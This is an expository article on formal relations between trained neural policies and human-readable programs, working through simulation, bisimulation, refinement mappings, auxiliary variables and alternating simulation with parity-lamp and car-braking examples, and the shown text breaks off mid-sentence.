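# Formal relations between learned policies and human-readable programs

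## Learned policies, readable programs and the states of each

A learned policy is a trained neural network that maps observations, and any memory it carries, to actions. Such networks steer simulated cars and solve puzzles. A training procedure adjusts the network's parameters, often millions of unnamed numbers, until its actions score well, so nobody writes down the rules it follows. An ordinary program for the same job has named variables and steps that a person can read, dispute and sometimes prove theorems about.

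A formal relation between a learned policy and a human-readable program uses an exact definition to link a particular network to a particular program, so that a conclusion about the program carries over to the network. Computer scientists developed several of these relations, including simulation, bisimulation and refinement, to compare machines long before anyone applied them to neural networks. Applying them requires describing both the network and the program in terms of states, inputs, steps and outputs.

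### What a network holds while it runs

The simplest policies keep no memory. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) examines one that drives a simulated car on a highway. It takes the positions and speeds of its own car and the cars around it, and returns three numbers, one each for braking, idling and accelerating. The car takes the action with the largest number, or the slower action if there is a tie.

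A neural network has layers between its input and its output. Each layer computes a list of numbers from the previous list, typically by multiplying those numbers by parameters, adding the products, and applying a simple nonlinear function to each sum. These intermediate numbers are called activations. The parameters are fixed by training, but the activations are recomputed for every input. The network state is the full set of activations at one moment. A feedforward network passes each input through its layers once, in one direction, and carries no activations over to the next input.

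Many policies return a probability distribution over actions instead of a single action. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a policy as a map from observations to such a distribution. To compare this kind of policy with a program, one can treat either the distribution or the most likely action as the policy's output.

A feedforward policy works well when the current observation shows everything that matters. Often it doesn't. One remedy is to feed in the last few observations together, but, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, a fixed window misses anything that happened before it opened. The other remedy is a recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) sets the two designs side by side. The memoryless policy computes its action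 from the observation alone. In the recurrent one, the observation and the old hidden state determine how the hidden state changes, and the action depends on the hidden state. In discrete steps, with $x_t$ for the observation, $h_t$ for the hidden state and $y_t$ for the action:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad y_t = g(h_t).$$

The hidden state is called "hidden" because it is neither input nor output, but anyone with a copy of the network can print it.

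A printout of a learned policy's state can be long. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) analyses a recurrent policy that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them. The network has three layers of 32 channels, and each channel is a 10×10 grid of numbers that covers the board. Each layer carries two such stacks from one move to the next, which makes 19,200 numbers in total. Some of them have a readable meaning. In certain channels, a high value at a given square means that a box on that square will later move in the channel's direction. To test whether the network relies on this memory, the researchers erased the carried-over values in the 59 channels they had identified as holding paths, and the solve rate dropped by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 path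 channels picked at random lowered it by 41.3%. So part of this hidden state functions as a plan, though the researchers could not find a label for 21 of the channels.

### Networks and programs as transition systems

A transition system consists of a set of states, a set of inputs and a rule that gives the next state for each state and input. Controllers also need a start state and an output for every step. If there are finitely many states, the result is a Mealy machine, which Vaandrager and Melse (2024) write as $(Q, q_0, \delta, \lambda)$ in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*. Here $Q$ is the set of states and $q_0$ is the start state. When a machine in state $q$ receives input $i$, it outputs $\lambda(q,i)$ and moves to $\delta(q,i)$.

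A recurrent network fits this form if $Q$ is allowed to be infinite. Its states are the possible values of the hidden state, $\delta$ is the update $f$, and $\lambda$ applies the update and then the output function $g$. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, define a network by such a pair of functions and call it "a deterministic, though possibly infinite, state machine". For a program, a state is an assignment of values to its variables, and a step is one pass through its main loop.

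Feedforward policies can also be described in terms of states, in two ways. If we consider only inputs and outputs, such a policy has a single state, because its output depends only on the current input. We can also count each layer as a step, with that layer's activations as the state. The second description is the useful one when the program to be matched has several stages.

A state is reachable if some sequence of allowed inputs leads to it from the starting state. Many states are unreachable. For example, a hidden state consisting of one number could in principle take any real value, but the network may only ever reach two of them.

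### A lamp, a program and two networks

A lamp with one button is about the smallest example that has all the parts. At each step the input *press* is 1 if somebody pushes the button and 0 if nobody does. The lamp starts off, and every push toggles it. The readable program has one variable and one line:

`lamp := lamp XOR press`

XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 when its two arguments differ and 0 when they agree. A press therefore flips *lamp*, and a step without a press leaves it unchanged. The output is "on" when *lamp* is 1.

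Researchers use the same task, called parity, as an elementary test of memory in networks. After each input, the network must output whether the number of 1s so far is odd. No memoryless policy can do this, because "no press" can arrive whether the lamp is on or off. A policy that sees only the last ten inputs also fails, because after ten steps without a press it sees only zeros in either case.

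Network A solves the task with a hidden state of one number. The state starts at +1 and changes sign at each press, and the network shows "on" when the state is negative. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (Chung, Choi and Kim, 2026) gives this recurrence as a minimal parity tracker, which multiplies the state by −1 if the input is 1 and by 1 if it is 0.

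Network B stores a point in the plane. The point starts at (1, 0) and makes a quarter turn about the origin at each press, so $(a, b)$ becomes $(-b, a)$. The network shows "on" when the second coordinate is larger than the first in absolute value, so each press switches the lamp on or off. Chung and colleagues use a similar rotation, by 120 degrees, to count in threes. *State Propagation Also Satisfies* (2026) describes a trained model that updates its state mainly by rotating it and whose tasks include parity.

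Three presses in a row give the following:

| Presses so far | Program: *lamp* | Network A | Network B | Display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1 | (1, 0) | off |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | (0, 1) | on |
| 2 | 0 | +1 | (−1, 0) | off |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | (0, −1) | on |

The last column applies to the program and both networks. The middle columns differ in more than notation, because after the third press the program and network A are back in the state they had after the first, while network B is at a new point and returns to (1, 0) only after the fourth press. Network A has two reachable states and network B has four, but nobody could tell this from the display.

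The number of reachable states has no upper limit. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) describes another solution to parity, which adds up all the 1s and outputs the remainder after division by two. Its hidden state keeps growing and needs $\log_2(t+1)$ bits of storage after $t$ inputs. In exact arithmetic, this solution is always correct and has infinitely many reachable states, but in a computer with finite precision it eventually fails.

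### Property, specification, reference program

People can mean much stronger or weaker things when they say that a network "does what it should". Prebet and colleagues illustrate the difference with a deliberately crude example. A car stands at a positive position $p$ on a line. Its controller picks a velocity $v$, which takes effect at once, and picks again within $T$ seconds.

A property is a statement about everything that may happen in a run, such as "the position stays positive forever" or "the two cars never collide". Properties like these concern the world as much as the controller, so proving one requires a model of how the car moves. A property also doesn't directly specify what the controller should do now.

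A specification states which behaviour is permitted in each situation. In the example, it permits every velocity with $p + Tv > 0$. If the car is at 10 metres and $T$ is 2 seconds, it permits any velocity above −5 metres per second. This guarantees the property because the car stays between $p$ and $p + Tv$ during the $T$ seconds, and both are positive. The same reasoning applies at the next choice. When a specification is treated as a transition system, it may allow several steps from the same state under the same input.

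A reference program is a readable program, with named variables and steps, proposed as an account of what the network computes. If it is deterministic, it allows exactly one action in each situation. "Drive back at the speed that would halve the distance in $T$ seconds" is one such program for the car, and "stand still" is another. Both satisfy the specification but make the car behave quite differently.

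A proof that a network stays within a specification, or has some property, does not show which program the network resembles. For example, the lamp never changes without a press, but neither does a lamp that is permanently off.

### From equal outputs to related states

Running a network and a reference program on many inputs and comparing their outputs can show that the two differ, but it can't prove that they are equivalent. Vaandrager and Melse observe that if the longest test has $N$ inputs, a machine may behave correctly for the first $N$ and differently from then on. For example, a lamp with a hidden counter that jams after the thousandth press passes every test with fewer presses.

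Testers address this by making an assumption about the machine's internal states. If the machine has at most $m$ states and the program has $n$, there are finite test suites that catch every fault. But their size grows exponentially in $m - n$, and a single extra yes-or-no variable can double the number of states. Vaandrager and Melse make a more permissive assumption, that every state of the machine lies within $k$ further inputs of a state reached by some sequence from a chosen set. The machine must still satisfy this assumption, and outputs alone cannot establish that it does. It is hard to see what would justify a small $m$ or $k$ for a network that carries 19,200 numbers.

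Even if training doesn't produce hidden counters, it produces other things with the same effect. Chung and colleagues trained networks on parity with sequences of up to 60 inputs, then tested them on lengths from 100 to 1,000, with 90% accuracy as the pass mark. A plain recurrent network and a Transformer, the design behind most language models, both passed at length 60. The recurrent network also passed at 1,000, but the Transformer, which processes all earlier inputs together and carries no recurrent hidden state, failed at all the greater lengths.

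Even the same design can give very different results from one training run to the next. AUSSM, one of the recurrent models in that study, updates its state by rotations. Three training runs of its one-layer version, with the same settings but different random seeds, reached a mean length of 533 on parity with a standard deviation of 451. The best setting reached 1,000. This is an example of what machine-learning researchers call underspecification, where the training data do not determine which of many functions the network learns to compute. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) traces it partly to size, since a network with more parameters than data points can fit the data in many ways. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) reports experiments in which models that differed only in their random seed scored alike on familiar data but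 varied widely on other data.

Failures can also occur on short inputs. Weiss and colleagues examined a recurrent network that had learned to recognise simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. The network still accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Their search, which used the network's hidden states, found this error in under two seconds, while 400 seconds of random sampling found no new errors.

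A relation between inner states would add two things to agreement on tests. The first is that it can establish agreement on input sequences of every length. Suppose each reachable state of network A is matched with a value of *lamp*, and from matching states every input produces equal outputs and leads to matching states again. Then the outputs agree at every step, which rules out a fault like the jammed counter. Network A has two reachable states and two possible inputs, so checking four single steps is enough.

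A network's outputs alone cannot show how it gets its answers. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) finds that language models trained to follow a series of rearrangements consistently learn one of two mechanisms. One of these first uses a parity shortcut to rule out some of the possible final arrangements. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) criticizes methods that replace a recurrent policy with a small state machine because the agent acts as if it followed the machine but is "not internally behaving this way". An account of the network's internal workings should identify which part of the network's state acts as each program variable, and what would happen if that part were changed.

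In network A, −1 corresponds to a lit lamp and +1 to a dark one. In network B, the points (0, 1) and (0, −1) must both correspond to *lamp* = 1, and neither coordinate's sign indicates whether the lamp is on.

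## Simulation, bisimulation and refinement defined

Matching network B's four points with the two values of *lamp* is a small instance of a problem that Robin Milner, a British computer scientist, described in 1970. Programmers often store data in an unnatural form to make a program run faster, but still think about it in its natural form. *where simulation came from* (2025) transcribes the opening of a handwritten memo in which Milner set out to state exactly how the program on the machine relates to "the ideal program that never got written". His example replaces every occurrence of a character in a text, so replacing "o" with "bar" in "foo" gives "fbarbar". The real program manipulates arrays of characters, while the ideal one works with whole strings. If the real program simulates the ideal one in Milner's sense, and the ideal one is correct, then the real one is correct too.

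With a learned policy, the network takes the place of the real program and the reference program that of the ideal one. Milner's programmer had the ideal program in mind while writing, but for a trained network somebody has to propose the ideal program after training, and the proposal may be wrong.

### Simulation

Write $q \xrightarrow{i/o} q'$ for a step in which a system in state $q$ receives input $i$, gives output $o$ and moves to $q'$. A simulation from a network to a program is a set $R$ of pairs, each made up of a network state and a program state, that meets two conditions:

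1. The pair of start states $(q_0, v_0)$ belongs to $R$.
2. If $(q, v)$ belongs to $R$ and the network has a step $q \xrightarrow{i/o} q'$, then the program has a step $v \xrightarrow{i/o} v'$ with the same input and output, and $(q', v')$ also belongs to $R$.

Lynch and Vaandrager (1995) call this a forward simulation in *Forward and Backward Simulations*. Their version also covers internal steps, which have no visible input or output.

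For network A, two pairs are enough:

$$R_A = \{(+1, 0),\ (-1, 1)\}.$$

The four steps to check are these:

| Pair | *press* | Network A moves to | *lamp* becomes | Both show | New pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, 0) | 0 | +1 | 0 | off | (+1, 0) |
| (+1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 1 | on | (−1, 1) |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 | 1 | on | (−1, 1) |
| (−1, 1) | 1 | +1 | 0 | off | (+1, 0) |

Every row ends in a pair that is already in $R_A$, so $R_A$ is a simulation. Network B needs four pairs:

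$$R_B = \{((1,0),0),\ ((0,1),1),\ ((-1,0),0),\ ((0,-1),1)\}.$$

A step without a press changes neither the network's state nor the program's, and both show the same thing in each of the four pairs, so four of the eight checks pass. The other four also pass, because a press takes each pair to the next one in the list, and the last pair back to the first, while both displays go on, off, on, off. If someone instead infers *lamp* from the sign of the second coordinate and so pairs (0, −1) with 0, the list fails at the next step without a press, when the network shows "on" and the program shows "off".

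These few checks cover input sequences of every length, because each step ends in a related pair from which the next step can start. The technique is to list the related pairs and check each one locally, without reasoning about whole runs. *where simulation came from* quotes Davide Sangiorgi, a student of Milner's, who regards this technique as perhaps the most important contribution of Milner's early papers.

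Authors disagree about which program should be said to simulate the other. Milner wrote that the real program simulates the ideal one, whereas many later writers would say that the ideal program simulates the real one. The phrase "a simulation from the network to the program" avoids the ambiguity. Milner (1971), in *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs*, defined the relation as a quasi-ordering. This means that every program simulates itself, and that if there is a simulation from one program to a second and from the second to a third, there is also one from the first to the third. A researcher can therefore relate a network to a short program by first relating it to a more detailed one.

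### Bisimulation

A simulation only requires the program to match every network step. A bisimulation also requires the network to match every program step, so if $(q,v)$ belongs to $R$ and the program has a step $v \xrightarrow{i/o} v'$, then the network has a step $q \xrightarrow{i/o} q'$ with $(q',v')$ in $R$.

Two systems can simulate each other without being bisimilar, because bisimulation requires a single pairing of states that works in both directions. For example, two faulty lamps both show "off" up to and including the first press. In lamp F, the first press loosens a wire, and from then on the lamp shows "on" or "off" at random at every step. In lamp G, the first press either loosens the wire or breaks it, and a lamp with a broken wire shows "off" forever. G simulates F because it can do everything that F can. F also simulates G, because a loose wire may happen to show "off" every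 time. But the lamps are not bisimilar. When G's wire breaks, F's wire can only be loose, and F may then show "on", which G can no longer do.

Milner's 1971 paper used the weaker notion, in which two programs are equivalent if each simulates the other. He regarded the resulting classes as approximations to algorithms, since programs in one class may differ in how they sequence steps and present data. Park's *Concurrency and Automata on Infinite Sequences* (1981) derived from Milner's simulation a general method for proving that two automata accept the same infinite sequences, and computer scientists generally credit Park with bisimulation. Some of the idea is older. *Standard Automata Theory and Process Algebra* (2022) notes that Milner and Park both referred to a textbook by Ginzburg, which used a similar condition to define when one automaton "covers" another.

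The two faulty lamps differ only because they make random choices. If the network and the program are instead deterministic and accept every input in every state, every simulation is a bisimulation. Given a pair $(q,v)$ in the simulation and any program step on input $i$, the network also has a step on $i$. By the definition of simulation, the program has a step on $i$ that matches the network's. The program has only one step on $i$, so this must be the step we started with.

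$R_A$ and $R_B$ are therefore bisimulations. Composing them through the program gives a bisimulation between the two networks. It pairs +1 with both (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and −1 with both (0, 1) and (0, −1), so bisimilar systems can have different numbers of states.

### Refinement and refinement mappings

A system refines a specification if the specification permits everything the system can do. *Faster Algorithms for Alternating Refinement Relations* (Chatterjee, Chaubal and Kamath, 2012) describes simulation as the local version of this idea, which compares the possible next steps state by state. The global version requires the specification to allow every complete sequence of inputs and outputs that the system can produce.

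The specification "the display changes only when somebody presses the button" can be written as a transition system with one variable, *shown*, which starts at "off". If nobody presses the button, the output must equal *shown*. If somebody does, either output is allowed, and *shown* takes the value of that output. Pairing +1 with "off" and −1 with "on" gives a simulation from network A to this specification. The pairing is not a bisimulation, because the specification allows the display to stay off after a press and network A does not.

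A simulation always proves refinement, by the same step-by-step argument as before. When the specification is nondeterministic, refinement can hold even though no simulation exists. Verifiers often look for a simulation anyway, because it is easier to check. *Alternating Refinement Relations* (Alur, Henzinger and colleagues) notes that, for systems with finitely many states, an algorithm can decide simulation in polynomial time, while comparing the full sets of behaviours is PSPACE-complete. Every known algorithm for a PSPACE-complete problem takes exponential time in the worst case.

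A refinement mapping is a function $f$ that assigns one specification state to each system state. Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport gave the standard account in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (1988), which sets four conditions. The function must leave the externally visible part of the state unchanged, map start states to start states, and map every system step either to a specification step or to no change. It must also map complete system behaviours to behaviours that meet any further requirement in the specification, for example that every request eventually gets an answer. Like the checks for the lamp, the first three conditions concern only single states and single steps.

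When both sides are deterministic and move in step, the conditions on steps reduce to two equations. With $\delta$ and $\lambda$ for the network's next state and output, and $\Delta$ and $\Lambda$ for the program's,

$$f(\delta(q,i)) = \Delta(f(q), i), \qquad \lambda(q,i) = \Lambda(f(q), i).$$

The first equation means that running the network for one step and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then running the program for one step. For network A, $f(h) = (1-h)/2$ turns +1 into 0 and −1 into 1. For network B, $f(a,b) = b^2$ gives 0, 1, 0, 1 at the four points.

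Such a function is an abstraction map, since it discards detail. Programmers also use abstraction maps when they replace an abstract data type with a concrete one. Abadi and Lamport mention a queue stored in an array, where $f$ maps the contents of the array to the sequence of waiting elements. The classic account of this practice is Hoare's *Proof of correctness of data representations* (1972). Hoare cited Milner's simulation paper and called his own article "little more than my belated understanding and formalisation" of earlier work. Lynch and Vaandrager call the function itself a "refinement", though the word usually refers to the relation that the function is used to prove.

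### Equal outputs already guarantee a simulation

How much does a simulation tell us about the inside of a network? Suppose that a network and a program are deterministic, accept every input in every state, and give equal outputs on every input sequence. For each finite input sequence $w$, let $q_w$ be the state the network reaches after $w$, and $v_w$ the state the program reaches. Now pair the states that share a history:

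$$R^* = \{(q_w, v_w) : w \text{ is a finite input sequence}\}.$$

The relation $R^*$ is a simulation. It contains the pair of start states, which comes from the empty sequence. For any pair $(q_w, v_w)$ in $R^*$ and any input $i$, the two outputs are the last outputs that the systems give on the sequence $wi$, and we assumed that these are equal. The new states are $q_{wi}$ and $v_{wi}$, which also form a pair in $R^*$.

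Conversely, if a simulation exists between the two systems, their outputs always agree, as in the lamp example. So for systems of this kind, a simulation exists exactly when the outputs always agree. Lynch and Vaandrager prove a version with weaker assumptions. It requires only that the program is deterministic and that every finite behaviour of the network is also a behaviour of the program. They describe the result as well known.

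The proof does not depend on what $q_w$ contains. For example, a network C could store the complete list of presses and recompute the display from it at every step. Its outputs match the lamp program's, so there is a simulation, which pairs each list with the parity of its entries. This pairing is correct, but finding the program state for a given list requires running the lamp program, toggling a bit at every 1 in the list. The program's computation therefore takes place in the pairing, and nothing in network C's memory acts as the variable *lamp*.

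Requiring a function instead of a set of pairs excludes no further networks if the program has no redundant states, meaning that any two of its states give different outputs on some future input sequence. $R^*$ is a function from network states to program states if any two histories that lead to the same network state also lead to the same program state. Suppose histories $w$ and $w'$ lead the network to the same state. The network then gives the same outputs on any future inputs after either history, and so does the program, because its outputs agree with the network's. If the program has no redundant states, $v_w$ and $v_{w'}$ must therefore be the same state. The lamp program has no redundant states, because 0 and 1 give different outputs on a single step without a press. So every network with the right outputs, including network C, has a refinement mapping to the lamp program.

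A simulation can still prove that the outputs always agree, but its existence alone is not enough to explain the network's internal workings.

### What can make a relation informative

One can require the map to be simple, because a map much simpler than the program cannot be carrying out the program's computation itself. *Lamp* can be read from network A by checking a sign and from network B by comparing two absolute values, but reading it from network C requires a computation that grows with the number of inputs. The definition of simulation does not specify how simple the map must be, so that limit must be chosen separately.

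One can also ask for a match at intermediate steps. Suppose a program computes the exclusive or of three bits in two stages:

`t := a XOR b`
`out := t XOR c`

A two-layer network D gives the same result as the program for all eight inputs, but its first layer computes *b* XOR *c* and passes *a* along. After that layer, inputs (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) have both led to the state (0, 0), while the program's *t* is 0 for the first input and 1 for the second. No function of network D's state can therefore recover *t*. The pairing by history still exists, but it matches one network state with two program states. Requiring a function from network states to program states therefore rules the program out as an account of network D. This requirement makes a difference here because the program has redundant intermediate states. Once the program has computed *t*, the combinations *t* = 0, *c* = 0 and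 *t* = 1, *c* = 1 lead to the same result.

The map must still be simple even when intermediate steps are required to match. If the first layer only copied all three bits, a map that takes the exclusive or of the first two copies would recover *t*, although the network had not yet computed anything. A theorem about causal abstraction shows that relations defined through interventions have a similar problem when the maps are unrestricted.

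Finally, one can require the relation to hold on states that ordinary runs never reach. Network B has two candidate maps: $b^2$, and a comparison that gives 1 if $|b| > |a|$ and 0 otherwise. They agree at the four reachable points. At (0.6, 0.8), however, $b^2$ is 0.64, which is not a possible value of *lamp*, while the comparison gives 1. A press takes that point to (−0.8, 0.6), where the comparison correctly gives 0. The comparison works at every point of the plane except on the two diagonals, where $|a| = |b|$ and the network shows "off" after any number of presses. So it still applies when rounding errors push the state slightly off its ideal position, or when an experimenter overwrites the state. The pairing by history has no entry for a state that no history produces.

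People who verify software usually narrow the set of states instead. Lynch and Vaandrager observe that in almost every real proof, people first establish invariants, which are facts true of all reachable states, and then use them to check the steps. This is sensible for proving what the system will do. It gives less support to a claim about which part of the network holds a variable, because that claim is also about what would happen if that part had a different value.

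### Several layers to one program step

Networks and programs rarely take steps of the same size. The lamp program toggles its variable in one line. An ordinary network needs two layers to do so, because exclusive or is not a weighted sum of its inputs followed by one simple nonlinear function of the usual kind. Let $l$ be the stored value and $p$ the press. The following two layers do the job:

$$u = \max(0,\ l + p), \quad w = \max(0,\ l + p - 1), \qquad l' = u - 2w.$$

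| $l$ | $p$ | After layer 1: $(u, w)$ | After layer 2: $l'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | (2, 1) | 0 |

The program has no state that corresponds to the network being partway through its layers. Abadi and Lamport handle this by allowing stuttering, or repeating a state. They treat two sequences of visible states as the same if they differ only in how many times a state repeats, and they let a refinement mapping send the states before and after a system step to the same specification state. The program can therefore stay in one state while the network computes its layers.

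The only map that works has the program take its one real step at layer 1 and stutter at layer 2, provided that nobody reads the display before the pass ends. The state after layer 1 already gives the new value of *lamp*, as $u - 2w$, but no longer determines the old one. For example, the state (1, 0) can come from a lamp that was off and received a press or from a lamp that was on and did not. When a researcher matches the layers of a real network with the lines of a program, deciding which layers count as stuttering is part of the hypothesis, and a wrong decision can make a correct program appear to fail.

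Unlimited stuttering would make the relation too easy to satisfy. A system that never does anything visible after its start would map to any specification with a matching start state, because every step would count as a stutter. The conditions on single steps allow this, but Abadi and Lamport's condition on complete behaviours rules it out if the specification requires something to happen eventually. The problem doesn't arise for a feedforward pass, which has a fixed number of layers, but it does for a policy that can take an unlimited number of internal steps before it acts.

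The program can also take more steps than the network. Abadi and Lamport give the example of two clocks that display hours and minutes but hide the seconds. The specification advances one second at a time, and the implementation advances ten. They look the same to an observer, but the specification takes fifty-nine hidden steps for each visible one, and the implementation takes too few steps to match them. Under Abadi and Lamport's definition, no refinement mapping exists until someone adds idle steps to the implementation. Lynch and Vaandrager's definition avoids this problem by letting one implementation step correspond to a sequence of specification steps. The same problem arises when a network layer carries out several lines of a program at once.

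### When the network computes earlier or later than the program

A map from network states to program states must determine the value of every program variable from the current network state. If the program still stores information that the network has used and discarded, no such map exists, even when the outputs agree.

*Revisiting Auxiliary Variables* (Merz, 2017) gives an example in which one system stores the set of all inputs so far and another stores only their maximum. The second implements the first, but the set cannot be computed from its maximum. The same thing happens with the lamp if we replace the one-bit program with one that counts presses and shows "on" when the count is odd. Network A's state after two presses is the same as after none, so no function of its state gives the count. The earlier argument for a function does not apply to the counting program because that program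 has redundant states, such as counts of 0 and 2, which lead to the same displays forever.

Adding a history variable solves this problem. It is an extra component that records the past and does not affect anything else. For network A, it can be a number $n$ that starts at 0 and goes up by one at each press. After three presses the combined state is (−1, 3), and the map $f(h, n) = n$ recovers the count. Abadi and Lamport require that every step of the extended system correspond to a step of the original or to no change, and that every step the original can take remain available whatever the history variable holds. These rules keep the visible behaviour the same.

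A simulation achieves the same result without the extra variable, because it may relate one network state to many program states. If we pair +1 with every even count and −1 with every odd count, all the checks succeed. Lynch and Vaandrager prove that, in general, a forward simulation exists exactly when one can add history to the system and then find a refinement mapping.

The location of the history matters, though, for claims about a network's inner workings. The number $n$ appears only in the verifier's proof, not in network A, so the proof shows that network A behaves like a program that counts, but not that it counts internally.

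The opposite mismatch occurs when the program makes a choice before the network does. Suppose a robot drives straight for one step and then turns left or right. The specification chooses a side during the first step, stores it in a variable *side*, and turns that way at the second step regardless of the sensor readings. The network drives straight, observes at the second step which side is clear, and turns that way. The specification permits every sequence of observations and actions that the network can produce, so the network refines it. Between the steps, however, the network is in a single state $m$, while *side* must already have a value. If $f(m)$ has *side* = left, the map fails when the right turns out to be clear, and if it has *side* = right, the map fails when the left does. A forward simulation fails too, because any specification state paired with $m$ has a fixed *side*, and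 one of the two observations makes the network turn the other way.

Lamport recalls, in a note on *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, that verifiers knew about history variables when Jim Saxe found a simple example that those variables could not handle. Saxe devised a more complicated rule for it, but Lamport realised that he could keep the ordinary rule by adding a prophecy variable. This variable stores a guess about the future, as a history variable stores a record of the past. For the robot, let $d$ be a guess made during the first step about which side will be clear. The middle state splits into ($m$, left) and ($m$, right), and the map sends each to the matching value of *side*. From ($m$, left), the extended system continues only if the left is clear. Together, the two guesses cover everything the original network can do.

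Lynch and Vaandrager's backward simulation works for the robot without a guess. It pairs $m$ with both values of *side* and checks the steps in reverse. For each network step and each partner of the state where the step ends, some partner of the state where the step began must lead to that end partner. If the network turned left, the partner with *side* = left can make the same turn. All partners of the network's start state must be start states of the program, so that the reconstructed run has a valid start.

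Abadi and Lamport allow a prophecy variable only finitely many guesses for each state, a restriction that history variables do not need. Without it, adding a prophecy variable can remove a behaviour. They consider a machine that counts up from 0 and may stop at any number, but must stop if it reaches 9. Adding a prophecy variable that guesses the maximum number of steps remaining does not change the machine's observable behaviour. If we remove the limit of 9, the original machine can also count forever, but the extended machine can't, because it starts with a finite guess and must stop once it has taken that many steps.

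Abadi and Lamport's main theorem is that if one specification implements another, then adding history and prophecy variables makes a refinement mapping possible, on three technical assumptions, one of which is that any finite stretch of visible behaviour leaves the higher-level specification only finitely many possibilities for its hidden state. Lamport and Merz (2017), in *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+*, turned the method into practical rules for TLA+, Lamport's specification language, including rules for variables that add stuttering. The theorem's generality helps in proving a system correct, since the method will not fail merely because two designs organise their work differently. However, it makes a mapping weaker evidence when the aim is to explain a network. Each auxiliary variable supplies something that the network's own state lacks, so a mapping that needs none supports a stronger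 claim about what the network stores.

### The controller's choices and the environment's

With the robot's prophecy variable added, the extended system has no step in state ($m$, left) for the observation that only the right is clear. This does no harm in the proof, since the other guess covers that observation. But ordinary refinement would also accept a controller that had no step at all for awkward observations, because its remaining behaviours are all permitted. Alur and colleagues call it a well-known problem that a component can satisfy the definition by constraining its environment.

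A trained network returns some output for every input, so it cannot refuse one. But a model that contains both the controller and its surroundings can exclude things the environment might do. The car in the earlier example picks a velocity and picks again within $T$ seconds, and the environment determines the length of the wait. If $T$ is 2, the specification allows waits of up to 2 seconds, but a model of the controller and its clock might allow waits of at most 1 second. If the car starts at 10 metres and drives at −4 metres per second, the model's car gets no closer than 6 metres before the next decision, while a real car might get to 2 metres. The model still refines the specification in the ordinary sense, because the specification allows everything the model does, even though the model omits all waits longer than 1 second.

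Alternating simulation separates the two sets of choices. Alur and colleagues explain it as a game between an antagonist, who tries to expose a mismatch, and a protagonist, who tries to keep the two systems matched. Each round starts from a pair of states, one in the system and one in the specification, and has four moves:

1. The antagonist makes the controller's choice in the system.
2. The protagonist makes the controller's choice in the specification.
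3. The antagonist makes the environment's choice in the specification.
4. The protagonist makes the environment's choice in the system, so that the visible parts of the two new states agree.

The protagonist wins by being able to continue forever. In symbols, with $c$ and $e$ for the controller's and environment's choices in the system and $c'$ and $e'$ for those in the specification, every round must satisfy

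$$\forall c\ \ \exists c'\ \ \forall e'\ \ \exists e$$

such that the resulting states are again in the relation. In an ordinary simulation, the antagonist makes every choice in the system and the protagonist makes every choice in the specification. Here the roles are reversed for the environment. The controller may do less than the specification allows, but the environment must be able to do at least as much in the system as in the specification.

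In the car example, suppose the elapsed time is visible. The antagonist picks a velocity of −4 for the car, and the protagonist may pick the same velocity in the specification, which allows any velocity above −5. The antagonist then chooses a wait of 2 seconds in the specification. The model has no 2-second wait for the protagonist to choose in response, so the relation fails, as it should.

If a system has only one agent, alternating simulation is the same as Milner's simulation. It also adds nothing when a deterministic network meets a deterministic program and both accept every input, because the controller never has more than one choice. It becomes useful when the specification permits several actions and the environment has moves of its own. Giving one side more power can then reduce the other's. Alur and colleagues compare two versions of a small system in which process *a* controls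 one true-or-false variable and process *b* controls another. In the second version, *b* may set both variables whenever both are false. Process *b* can still bring about everything it could before, and more, but *a* has less control. Whether the second version is an acceptable replacement for the first depends on which process is the controller and which is the environment.

For systems with finitely many states, Alur and colleagues show that an algorithm can decide alternating simulation in polynomial time, as with ordinary simulation. The corresponding comparison of whole behaviours is EXPTIME-complete, so any algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case.

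## Proving that a controller's actions stay within a specification

Refinement concerns only what a system does, so a proof of it can ignore a trained network's internals and treat the network as a function from observations to actions. Much of the work is in writing the specification, which has to rule out actions that make a crash unavoidable, even when the crash is still several seconds away.

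### A specification for braking

A car drives at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. It can brake at 5 m/s², and its controller picks a new action every second. If it brakes now, it stops after $10^2/(2 \cdot 5) = 10$ metres. If it first accelerates at 2 m/s² for one second, it covers 11 metres, reaches 12 m/s and needs another 14.4 metres to stop, for a total of 25.4 metres.

| Action for the next second | Distance in that second | Braking distance afterwards | Total | At 30 m | At 20 m |
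|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 7.5 m | 2.5 m | 10 m | permitted | permitted |
| Keep speed | 10 m | 10 m | 20 m | permitted | forbidden |
| Accelerate | 11 m | 14.4 m | 25.4 m | permitted | forbidden |

The specification permits an action if the total distance the car would travel before stopping is less than the distance to the obstacle. If the obstacle is 20 metres away and keeping speed gives a total of exactly 20 metres, that action fails because the car would be touching the obstacle when it stopped.

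In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) explain that blocking actions that lead directly to an unsafe state is not enough, because a safe state can still make a later failure unavoidable. A rule that looked only one second ahead would allow the car to accelerate when it is 20 metres from the obstacle. After that second, the car would still be 9 metres away, but it would need 14.4 metres to stop.

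For a speed $v$, an acceleration $a$, available braking $b$ and at most $T$ seconds until the next decision, the condition is

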